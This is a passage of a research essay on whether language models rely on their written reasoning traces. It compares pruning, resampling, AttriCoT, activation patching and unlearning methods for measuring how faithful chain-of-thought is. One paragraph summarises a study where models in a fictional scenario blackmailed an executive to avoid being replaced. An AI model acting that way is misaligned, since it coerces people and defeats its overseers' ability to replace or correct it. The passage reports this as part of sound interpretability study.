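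Researchers tested the low-scoring steps together in a pruning experiment. They ranked the steps of each trace by score, removed some of the lowest- or highest-scoring ones, and had the model answer from the rest. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy on MATH when they removed up to half of its steps, starting with the lowest-scoring, but its accuracy fell quickly when they started with the highest-scoring. The second result makes the first more informative, because if the model could have answered all these problems without the text, it would not have mattered which steps were removed.

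Even so, as with Garcia's small model, a step that the model no longer needs may have helped it write the text that remains.

The researchers also trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 pruned traces. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%, while the average length fell from 732 to 488 tokens. The paper reports this as a 66% reduction, but 488 is about 67% of 732, so the reduction was about 33%.

### Asking for the answer too early

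To compute the True-Thinking Score for a step, a tester removes every step after it. Suppose a trace has two steps and the model needs both to answer. When the tester scores the first, the second is missing, so the model can't answer whether the first step is intact or altered. The first step scores 0 and the second scores 0.5. In a chain of ten necessary steps, only the last would score above 0, unless the model could work out the remaining steps without writing them.

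The error can also go the other way. In the trace that works out a product twice, the first calculation scores 1 because the check isn't there to back it up, and the check scores 0.5. The post reports that later steps score higher on average. That could reflect how models reason, but asking for the answer early would tend to produce the same pattern.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, compare early requests with resampling, in which the model writes the rest of the trace again. They used a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and ten maths problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each sentence in a trace:

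1. Keep the text before the sentence and have the model continue 100 times.
2. Keep the sentence as well and have the model continue 100 times.
3. From the first set, discard continuations that begin with a sentence of similar meaning.
4. Measure how far apart the two distributions of final answers are.

Calculations ranked as most important when the model was asked to answer early. With resampling, the highest-ranked sentences were those that set out a plan or expressed doubt about the work so far. A plan such as "Let me convert this to decimal first" doesn't help a model that has to answer immediately, but it can determine which calculations the model writes next.

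Resampling takes a lot of compute. Bogdan and colleagues' traces averaged 144 sentences, so sampling 100 continuations from each position requires about 14,400 continuations per trace. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* proposes predicting a sentence's importance from the model's internal activity instead.

### When the model writes the step again

A model that continues from an edited trace can also repair it. In a separate experiment, Gao changed one number in a GPT-4 trace, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The model still reached the right answer on 68% of the problems it had originally solved, and on 65% of those it could solve only with a trace. Screening out questions that a model can answer directly therefore doesn't rule out that it reaches the answer by correcting the error in later steps.

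Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, deal with this by resampling until an idea stays out of the rest of the trace. They call the number of attempts the idea's resilience, and then measure how the outcome differs in the continuations without the idea.

The main test used traces in which four models blackmailed an executive at a fictional company. In the scenario, an AI email assistant learns that the executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. Ordinary resampling gave similar importance to every type of sentence. When continuations in which a removed idea came back were excluded, sentences that planned the blackmail stood out as important, while sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect. Ordinary resampling had hidden the importance of the plans because the models could usually restore a missing one.

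The Halpern–Pearl definitions call for keeping a written backup idle, but this method does so only for later text and leaves in place any earlier sentence with the same idea. The continuations in which an idea never returns may also be unusual in other ways, so the missing idea may not explain all of the difference in outcomes. The True-Thinking Score alters the earlier text but ignores the later text. A tester could combine the two methods to rule out written backups in both the earlier and the later text.

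Neither kind of resampling helps much when a model is likely to succeed whichever step it starts from. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that the share of responses with a high chance of success from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61% when models used their thinking mode. In such responses, resampling may not find any step that matters. Bogdan and colleagues avoided this by choosing problems that the model often failed to solve.

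### The probability of necessity and sufficiency

*Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* also has a model rewrite the trace. Its score for a step is the probability that the original trace gives the correct answer and that a trace with the step replaced, and everything after it rewritten, does not. The method scores only traces that reach the correct answer. If such a trace always does so, the formula becomes

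score = 1 − *P*(correct answer after the replacement)

If three of ten rewritten traces succeed, the step scores 0.7. This score measures only necessity, and sufficiency has become a pass-or-fail check on the whole trace. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* makes the same criticism.

A second model judges whether each rewritten trace is coherent and logical and whether its answer is right. In one version, a stronger model also writes the replacements. The score then measures whether a good solution is possible without the step, which may have little to do with whether the original model used it.

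Removing low-scoring steps cut the average GSM8K trace from 8.1 steps to 2.0, and accuracy rose from 90% to 97%. On AIME, the average fell only from 12.5 to 12.3. This difference could arise because traces on hard problems have fewer backup steps, or because the method prunes only traces that reach the correct answer. Fewer than one in five AIME traces did so, so most may never have been eligible for pruning.

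### AttriCoT

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, fit structural equations to a single trace. Their method, AttriCoT, divides the question, trace and answer into units, such as sentences. For each unit that the model wrote, the equation is

log-probability of the unit = *γ* + *β*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *β*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + …

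where *x*<sub>1</sub> is 1 if the first earlier unit is present and 0 if it is missing, and so on. The coefficient *β*<sub>1</sub> is that unit's importance.

By default, AttriCoT deletes one unit at a time. Without a penalty for large coefficients, each unit's coefficient is the fall in log-probability when that unit is deleted. Like Project Ariadne, this method tests only simple dependence, so two steps that are each enough for the answer both get a coefficient of 0.

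A second version also deletes randomly chosen pairs, as many as there are units. With 20 units, it has about a one in ten chance of trying the pair that matters. Even if it does, the equation has no term for how two units combine. Suppose the answer's log-probability is 0 if either of two steps is present and −8 if neither is. Fitting the equation to all four combinations gives each step a coefficient of 4. The coefficients are also 4 if both steps are necessary, so that the log-probability is −8 whenever either is missing.

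Wei and colleagues judged each ranking by deleting its top units, up to a fifth of the earlier text, and measuring how much less likely the later text became. On GSM8K, AttriCoT did 3–19% better than the stronger version of a related masking method from *Thought Anchors*. Adding pairs improved its results by less than 1%. Redundant pairs may be rare, but the gain could also be small because the method tries few pairs and can't represent the redundancy it finds. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that linear equations and single deletions are limitations, and suggest equations with "and" and "or" as an alternative.

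AttriCoT has one clear advantage over asking for the answer early, because it measures the effect of each unit on every later unit. A tester can therefore trace an early step through the calculation it led to and on to the answer. The model doesn't have to write any new text for this.

The following table compares how the methods score the later of two steps. The Thought Anchors entries assume that the model doesn't restore a missing step.

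| Method | Model runs for 20 steps | Score if either step is enough | Score if both are necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 1,048,576 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| True-Thinking Score | 80 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of necessity and sufficiency, with 10 rewrites per step | 200 | 0 | 1 |
| AttriCoT, single deletions | About 20 | 0 | High |
| Thought Anchors resampling | About 2,000 | Near 0 | High |

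If an unwritten route is enough to produce the same answer after every edit, all five methods score the step's effect on the answer at about 0.

### Unnatural text

A model might respond to the strangeness of an edited trace instead of to the missing reasoning. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into traces that were leading to blackmail or whistleblowing. Sentences written by hand or taken from other traces usually had little effect on the outcome. Sentences of similar meaning had much larger effects when the model itself had produced them at that point. In the blackmail traces, about a quarter of the handwritten sentences had no effect even on the text immediately around them, compared with 11% of the model's own.

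*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) found the opposite error. On simple lookup tasks with small Qwen3 models, text edits made steps look more influential than interventions on the models' internal activity did. The paper notes that a text edit is visible to the model in its context. Unnatural text can therefore make a tester underestimate or overestimate how much a model uses a step, so shifting every score the same way can't correct for it.

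Where possible, the True-Thinking Score changes only numbers, which keeps most of the wording intact. But changing many numbers separately can leave a context full of contradictions. In one of the paper's examples, the model simplifies a trigonometric expression to cot *x* and then checks the result. The altered check has random new exponents and no longer makes mathematical sense. The model's confidence in cot *x* changed by less than one part in 100 billion, and the paper presents the check as decorative. The confidence may instead have stayed almost the same because the model ignored a nonsensical line, or because it could simplify the expression without the trace.

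A commenter on Gao's post suggested that a model may treat a slightly wrong number as a typo and continue with the right one. Another commenter suggested giving less weight to errors that are easy to correct, such as a miscopied figure, because ignoring them is weak evidence about whether the model needed the harder calculations.

### Where to draw the line

Calling a step decorative requires a cut-off. A True-Thinking Score of 0.005 means that the two effects add up to one percentage point of probability. Near 100%, a change that small can greatly alter the odds. If altering a step in one context lowers the answer's probability from 99.9999% to 99%, the odds fall from about a million to one to 99 to one. If altering it has no effect in the other context, the score is just under 0.005.

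The same cut-off may also mean different things for different models. Ye and colleagues point out that raw sensitivity measures vary with a model's baseline sensitivity and the scale of its outputs. Part of the gap between Qwen3.6-35B and Kimi-K2.6 could therefore reflect the models' confidence rather than how they use their traces.

The paper stresses that its score is continuous and gives some evidence of where a cut-off might lie. The researchers tried to make a Nemotron model use steps it had been ignoring by adding a pattern of internal activity taken from higher-scoring steps. Patterns from steps that scored below 0.03 had almost no effect, which suggests that 0.005 is a cautious cut-off, at least for that model. But the DeepSeek model's average score on AIME was also about 0.03, and most of its steps scored low, so raising the cut-off to 0.03 would probably label most of its reasoning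 decorative. Reporting the whole distribution of scores, along with the scores produced by harmless rewording, lets readers see how much a headline percentage depends on the cut-off.

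## Intervening on activations when text edits cannot separate the routes

Text edits can't show whether an unwritten route was active while the original trace was in place. Someone who can read and change the model's activations has a better chance of finding out.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to the numbers in it. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block processes each token separately. The model's activations are the numbers that these parts produce for a given input.

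In activation patching, a researcher overwrites some of the activations in one run with activations saved from another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with two prompts:

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite the output of one layer with the saved version.
3. See how far the model's preference has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
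4. Repeat for the other layers.

A large shift means the patched layer carries information about which landmark the sentence names. The prompts are otherwise identical, so the patch leaves the rest of what the layer carries roughly unchanged. Ablation is a blunter method that replaces a part's output with zeros or an average.

Patching helps because the three ways of combining a trace with an unwritten route differ in their intermediate steps, even though they give the same answer for every setting of *T* and *L*. Suppose that both routes are available and that a researcher can measure how much each one adds to the answer's score:

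| Structure | Trace adds | Unwritten route adds, with the trace in place | Unwritten route adds, after the trace is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trace preempts | A lot | Nothing | A lot |
| The unwritten route preempts | Nothing | A lot | A lot |
| Both act | A lot | A lot | A lot |

### Mueller's argument

Patching can have the same problems as text edits. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability researchers assume the counterfactual theory of causation and inherit its faults. They may treat counterfactual dependence as transitive, which the case of the hiker and the boulder contradicts, and they miss redundant causes when they ablate one part at a time.

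Mueller's example has two neurons that both feed a third, *B*. Either can raise *B* almost to its maximum, so the second adds very little once the first is active. To put numbers on this, let each active neuron add 8 to *x*, and let

*B* = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>4 − *x*</sup>)

| Active neurons | *x* | *B* |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.02 |
| Either one | 8 | 0.98 |
| Both | 16 | 1.00 |

Ablating either neuron alone lowers *B* by only 0.02, so a researcher looking for large effects would dismiss both. Ablating them together lowers *B* by 0.98.

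Mueller recommends injecting activity as well as removing it. If both neurons start inactive, switching on either one raises *B* from 0.02 to 0.98. Heimersheim and Nanda give similar advice in terms of logic gates. If either of two parts is enough on its own, restoring one in a corrupted run reveals its effect, whereas corrupting one in a clean run does not. If both parts are necessary, the reverse is true. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) combines restoring and corrupting to recover both kinds of gate.

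Injection shows that a part can produce the effect, but not that it did so in the original run, because an idle backup would also pass the test. A tester who wants to know whether a model used its trace can use injection as a good way to find candidates, but needs another method to determine which of them was active in that run.

Different data can also help separate the routes. Mueller imagines one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political ones, both of which make a country's name more likely. The two may look interchangeable on a narrow set of questions, but a wider set would include cases where only one is active.

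### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Researchers had already found backups inside language models. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early model with 144 attention heads, picks the next word in text like "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed a drink to". Three heads copy the right name, Mary, to the end of the sentence. When the researchers disabled all three, the model's preference for Mary over John fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over the copying. The researchers identified eight of these heads and called them backup name movers.

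They found the heads by path patching, which changes what one part of the model sends to a chosen later part and leaves its other outputs unchanged. Unlike ordinary patching, this can distinguish whether A affects C through B or affects C directly while B adjusts the strength of the signal, because only the second arrangement has a direct connection from A to C.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports something similar in a 7-billion-parameter model recalling facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute more. In the middle layers, such changes made up for about 70% of the drop in the answer's logit. This model was trained without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a model during training. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backups came from dropout.

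McGrath and colleagues describe self-repair with a small equation. A part *x* normally has the value *u*, and the output is

*y* = *x* + *f*, where *f* is 0 if *x* = *u*, and *u* otherwise

If *u* = 1, then *f* behaves like the idle unwritten route *R*. Setting *x* to 0 activates *f*, so *y* stays at 1. Holding *f* at 0 while setting *x* to 0 gives *y* = 0, so *x* was an actual cause under Halpern's 2015 definition. The researchers ask whether the original layer or the parts that compensate for its loss should be held responsible for the output, and suggest using Halpern's work to decide. In this toy case, his definition selects the original layer.

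They also measure a direct effect, which is how changing one part would affect the output if every other part kept its actual value. This is close to what the theory requires. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so they can estimate a layer's direct effect from its output alone. Ablation measures the total effect, which also includes the response of later layers. The two measures differed in most layers.

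Mueller classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption, and says that simple ablation would find the main cause but not the backup. If the backup compensated fully, though, ablation would find neither. In practice, ablation finds the main cause because most backups compensate for only part of the lost effect.

Ablating a component can appear to activate a backup when it only stops a later component from cancelling part of the first one's output. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) describes such cases. Suppose a head adds 1 to the answer's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3, even though nothing has replaced the head's contribution. In McGrath and colleagues' data, nearly all the compensation for ablating layer 23 came from feed-forward blocks that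 had been cancelling part of the signal.

Another source of self-repair is normalisation, which rescales the running total before the model picks a token. Removing a head usually shrinks the total, and the rescaling then amplifies whatever remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair. They also found that self-repair varies greatly from token to token and sometimes overcompensates for the loss. So when ablation has a small effect, a researcher still has to check whether another part of the model took over the removed part's function.

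### Whether redundant causes act together

Mueller argues that missing even a few of the many possible causes could bias researchers' findings, because models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others. He also argues that overdetermination is a problem even though effects in a neural network are continuous rather than yes-or-no, because redundant parts can still have small individual effects, and because researchers usually end up applying a threshold that turns their continuous measurements into yes-or-no verdicts.

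He concedes that the effects of several causes in a neural network usually add up, so each cause has a measurable effect. He also acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, although there were examples of preemption.

*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) studied a language model with a custom feed-forward layer in which many units carry the distinction between function words, such as "the", and content words. Changing a single unit had almost no effect on the model's predictions. Removing the distinction from the whole layer's output did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of the same size. The model clearly relied on the distinction and didn't need any one unit to carry it, but these results don't show that a single unit would have been enough.

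*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) fits Mueller's additive picture better. In GPT-2, when a particular name was the right answer, removing one internal feature tied to that name lowered the model's preference for it by 0.67 logits on average. But the model was still correct on 98% of prompts after fifteen such features were removed together.

A researcher would have to test parts in combination to demonstrate simultaneous overdetermination. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits, either of which could reproduce the model's behaviour alone. They therefore require a proposed circuit to keep matching the full model as they disable various sets of parts. Their own circuit passed with random sets, but a targeted search found sets for which the mismatch was as large as 87% of the model's original preference for the correct name.

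*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) sets a similarly strict standard. If a method labels some parts unimportant for an input, removing any combination of them should leave the output intact. Labelling two redundant parts unimportant would fail this standard, because removing both would change the output. There are too many combinations to test them all, so the paper's method samples them.

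### Switching the answer to a predicted target

In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane applied patching to a model's own written steps. They gave two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B, lists of invented facts and asked them to follow chains of 2 to 6 links, writing down each intermediate name. They used 50 questions for each chain length. The names were nonsense words, so the models could not have learned the facts in training.

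Here is a two-link example in the same style. The mentor of Tovin is Grell, the rival of Grell is Pashu, and the rival of Zorb is Mikkel. Who is the rival of Tovin's mentor? The model should write "Grell" and then answer "Pashu". The test has four stages:

1. Change one fact, so that Tovin's mentor is Zorb, and let the model write its steps. Save its activations where it writes "Zorb".
2. Return to the original facts and the original trace, up to the end of the step that reads "Grell".
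3. Overwrite the activations at "Grell" with those saved from "Zorb", at one layer, and let the model continue.
4. Count a success only if the final answer is "Mikkel".

The visible text still reads "Grell". A patch that merely confused the model would be unlikely to produce "Mikkel", so a success is good evidence that the content of the step reached the answer. The researchers used only runs in which the model had originally answered correctly in the right format, which left 224 of 250 for Qwen3-4B. These are that model's results, with the internal patches to the trace at layer 8 of 36:

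| Intervention | Answers that switched to the predicted target |
|---|---|
| Patch the step | 76.9% |
| Patch a random place outside the steps | 11.3% |
| Patch the fact in the prompt, then write the trace again | 83% |
| Patch after the answer | 0% |
| Replace the name in the text of the step | 88.2% |

The researchers treat 83% as the most that patching could achieve and say the steps reach about 96% of it, but 76.9 divided by 83 is about 93%. Patching stopped working by layer 20, which suggests the model had read the step's content in earlier layers.

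On the same items, 111 answers switched only after the text edit and 14 switched only after the patch. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much models use their steps. In the original run, the written step and any unwritten calculation agreed, so the model could have taken the name from either. When a researcher changes the written name, the model has to continue from a text that contradicts the facts it was given, and it may follow the text instead of the facts. The edit would then make the model look more dependent on the written step than it was in the original run.

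But the patch may also understate use, because it leaves "Grell" readable in the layers below the patched one, whereas a text edit changes every layer. The text edit's 88.2% is above the supposed maximum for patching, so part of the gap probably comes from patches that didn't fully take effect. The gap was widest on the easiest questions, at 20 percentage points for two links compared with 7 for six. This pattern fits the researchers' explanation, since an unwritten route is most likely to be available on short chains.

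Each success counts against the structure in which the unwritten route alone determines the answer, because changing the step would have no effect in that structure. A failure is another null result. The unwritten route may have supplied the original answer, or it may have taken over when the patched step conflicted with the facts. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane don't report how often the models could answer without writing any steps, a figure that would have helped to interpret the failures.

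The smaller model was less responsive to patching. At its best middle layer, patching switched 54.8% of its answers, and the rate fell from 68% with two links to 30% with six. Qwen3-4B's rate stayed between 75% and 79%. The researchers interpret this as the smaller model's steps becoming only narration on longer chains. But the answers would then have to come from an unwritten route, which is hard to reconcile with the drop because such a route should be less available as chains grow. The patch may instead have disrupted the weaker model more, and only 120 of that model's 250 runs were usable.

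The study has other limits. It covers one family of small models and one artificial task, and the models always chose their most likely next token. The researchers had to cut the patch short when the original and replacement names had different numbers of tokens. Patching the earliest layers is nearly the same as swapping the word itself, so the researchers prefer the results from layer 8.

### When the answer is settled

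A model can use an unwritten route only if it has worked out some result without the text. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, looked for such results with linear probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a value, here a single digit, from a model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the value in an easily readable form.

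One type of problem reads "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". The model copies out the equations, writes that B is 5, and then writes that A is 6. Kudo and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer and each position in the text. Before Qwen2.5-7B began its trace, the best probe for A was right 18% of the time and the best probe for B was right 51% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing. After the trace began, probes for both reached at least 97%. Eight other models showed the same pattern.

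Kudo and colleagues then patched in activations from a different problem. The model often switched to that problem's answer when they patched the later part of the trace, but rarely when they patched the original question. Patching had the largest effect at the last equations that stated the relevant values. They conclude that the model works out its answer while it writes, and that the trace therefore faithfully reflects its computation.

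The switches are strong evidence that the trace carried the answer. Patching the question did not change the answer, but that result is less informative because the researchers left the written trace in place, with the original values still in it. An unwritten route from the question could have contributed without being needed, or not contributed at all. The probes are better evidence about this route because they detected little sign of the final answer before the trace began, though the answer might have been there in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

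These problems also suit written reasoning unusually well, and the researchers expect the result may differ on tasks where a model doesn't need to write out its reasoning. They cite a 2025 study by Cox in which activations at the end of the prompt already predicted the final answer on some tasks, such as judging statements about sports.

### Features and knowledge that both routes share

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, compare a direct answer with an answer after a trace, and use only cases where the two agree. These are the cases in which redundancy is most likely. They break down the activations at the answer position with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They then remove the features that are active in both runs from the direct run, and calculate

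Δ*p* = *P*(answer) − *P*(answer without the shared features)

Across five models and four sets of questions, removing the shared features lowered the answer's probability far more than removing the same number of other active features. Removing the shared features from the run with the trace also had a large effect. The amount of overlap predicted Δ*p* poorly, which is a good reason to intervene on features instead of only counting the shared ones.

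This suggests that the written and unwritten routes end in some of the same features. It doesn't show how the model reached those features in either run, because blocking them would block both routes without revealing which one the model used. The paper also suggests that a Δ*p* near 0 may be a sign of post-hoc rationalisation, but the remaining features might have been enough to produce the answer.

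Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, developed the forgetting test that Zaman and Srivastava used. They argue that deleting a step from the text leaves its knowledge in the model's parameters, where the model can still recover it. They therefore train the model to make the content words of one step less likely, and check that its answers to unrelated questions mostly stay the same. They count the step as faithful if the model then changes its answer when responding without a reasoning trace.

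Tutek and colleagues compared making a model forget a reasoning step with inserting a mistake into the text, using four models and four sets of multiple-choice questions. Forgetting a step changed more answers in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. With Llama-3-8B on OpenBookQA, forgetting a step changed the answer for 44% of traces, while inserting a mistake changed it for 18%.

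The paper lists three possible explanations for a null result: the training missed the model's real reasoning path, the model had several valid paths and lost only one, or the trace was unfaithful. It therefore treats its score as a lower bound on faithfulness.

A positive result shows that the unwritten route relied on knowledge stated in the step, because the model answers without a trace both before and after the training. A trace could describe that knowledge accurately without affecting the answer. The method is therefore a reasonable test of one kind of faithfulness, but it can't show that the model used the trace.

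### Freezing the unwritten route

The formal definitions of actual cause call for a different experiment, in which a researcher removes the trace's contribution while holding the unwritten route at its actual level of activity. None of the studies above does this. With activation patching, it might go as follows:

1. Run the model on the question and its original trace, and save the activations.
2. Have the model answer without a trace, and use path patching to find which connections carry information from the question to the answer.
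3. Blank out every line of the trace that supplies the answer, keeping the text the same length. Run the model again while overwriting those connections with their activity from stage 1.
4. For comparison, blank out the same lines without freezing anything.

If the answer survives stage 4 but not stage 3, the trace produced the original answer and the unwritten route was a backup. If it survives both, the unwritten route was already doing enough. A mirror-image run then shows whether the trace was doing enough as well. The researcher silences the unwritten route and holds the written route at its own saved activity. Together, the two runs separate the three structures:

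| Structure | Blank out the trace, freeze the unwritten route | Silence the unwritten route, freeze the written route |
|---|---|---|
| The trace preempts | Answer lost | Answer kept |
| The unwritten route preempts | Answer kept | Answer lost |
| Both act | Answer kept | Answer kept |

In a real model the results would be matters of degree, so the researcher should record the answer's logit in each run.

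Locating the unwritten route is the hardest part. The two routes may run through the same attention heads, since a head that copies names or numbers can take them from the question in one run and from the trace in another. Freezing the whole head would freeze both routes, so the procedure freezes connections instead. Models can also do unwritten calculation while they process the tokens of a trace, as Kimi K2's benefit from counting to 50 suggests. Deleting the trace would then remove some of the places where the unwritten route operates, so the edited text has to stay the same length. The route a model takes without a trace may also differ from the one it takes with a trace.

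Self-repair complicates the freezing because unfrozen parts of the model may compensate when the researcher blanks out the trace, just as backup name movers appeared only after Wang and colleagues had disabled the main ones. After each round, the researcher can look for new contributors and freeze them too. Freezing every later layer would prevent self-repair, but it would also block the written route, which passes through those layers to reach the answer.

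The frozen state is also unnatural. Each saved activation comes from a real run, but the model may never combine a blank trace with internal activity that fits a complete one. Rushing and Nanda warn that ablation can create activations that no input would produce, and that models may then behave erratically. They suggest not setting activations to zero, holding the normalisation factor fixed, and patching paths instead of whole components. Even then, the model could lose the answer because freezing broke something. To check, the researcher can put a different result in the trace, keep the unwritten route frozen, and see whether the model gives that result. If it doesn't, freezing has probably damaged the written route.

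Mueller proposes developing methods first on small models built to contain known cases of overdetermination and preemption. The freezing experiment would be a good one to test this way, because a researcher who had trained a small model to ignore its trace whenever it could answer directly would know what result to expect.
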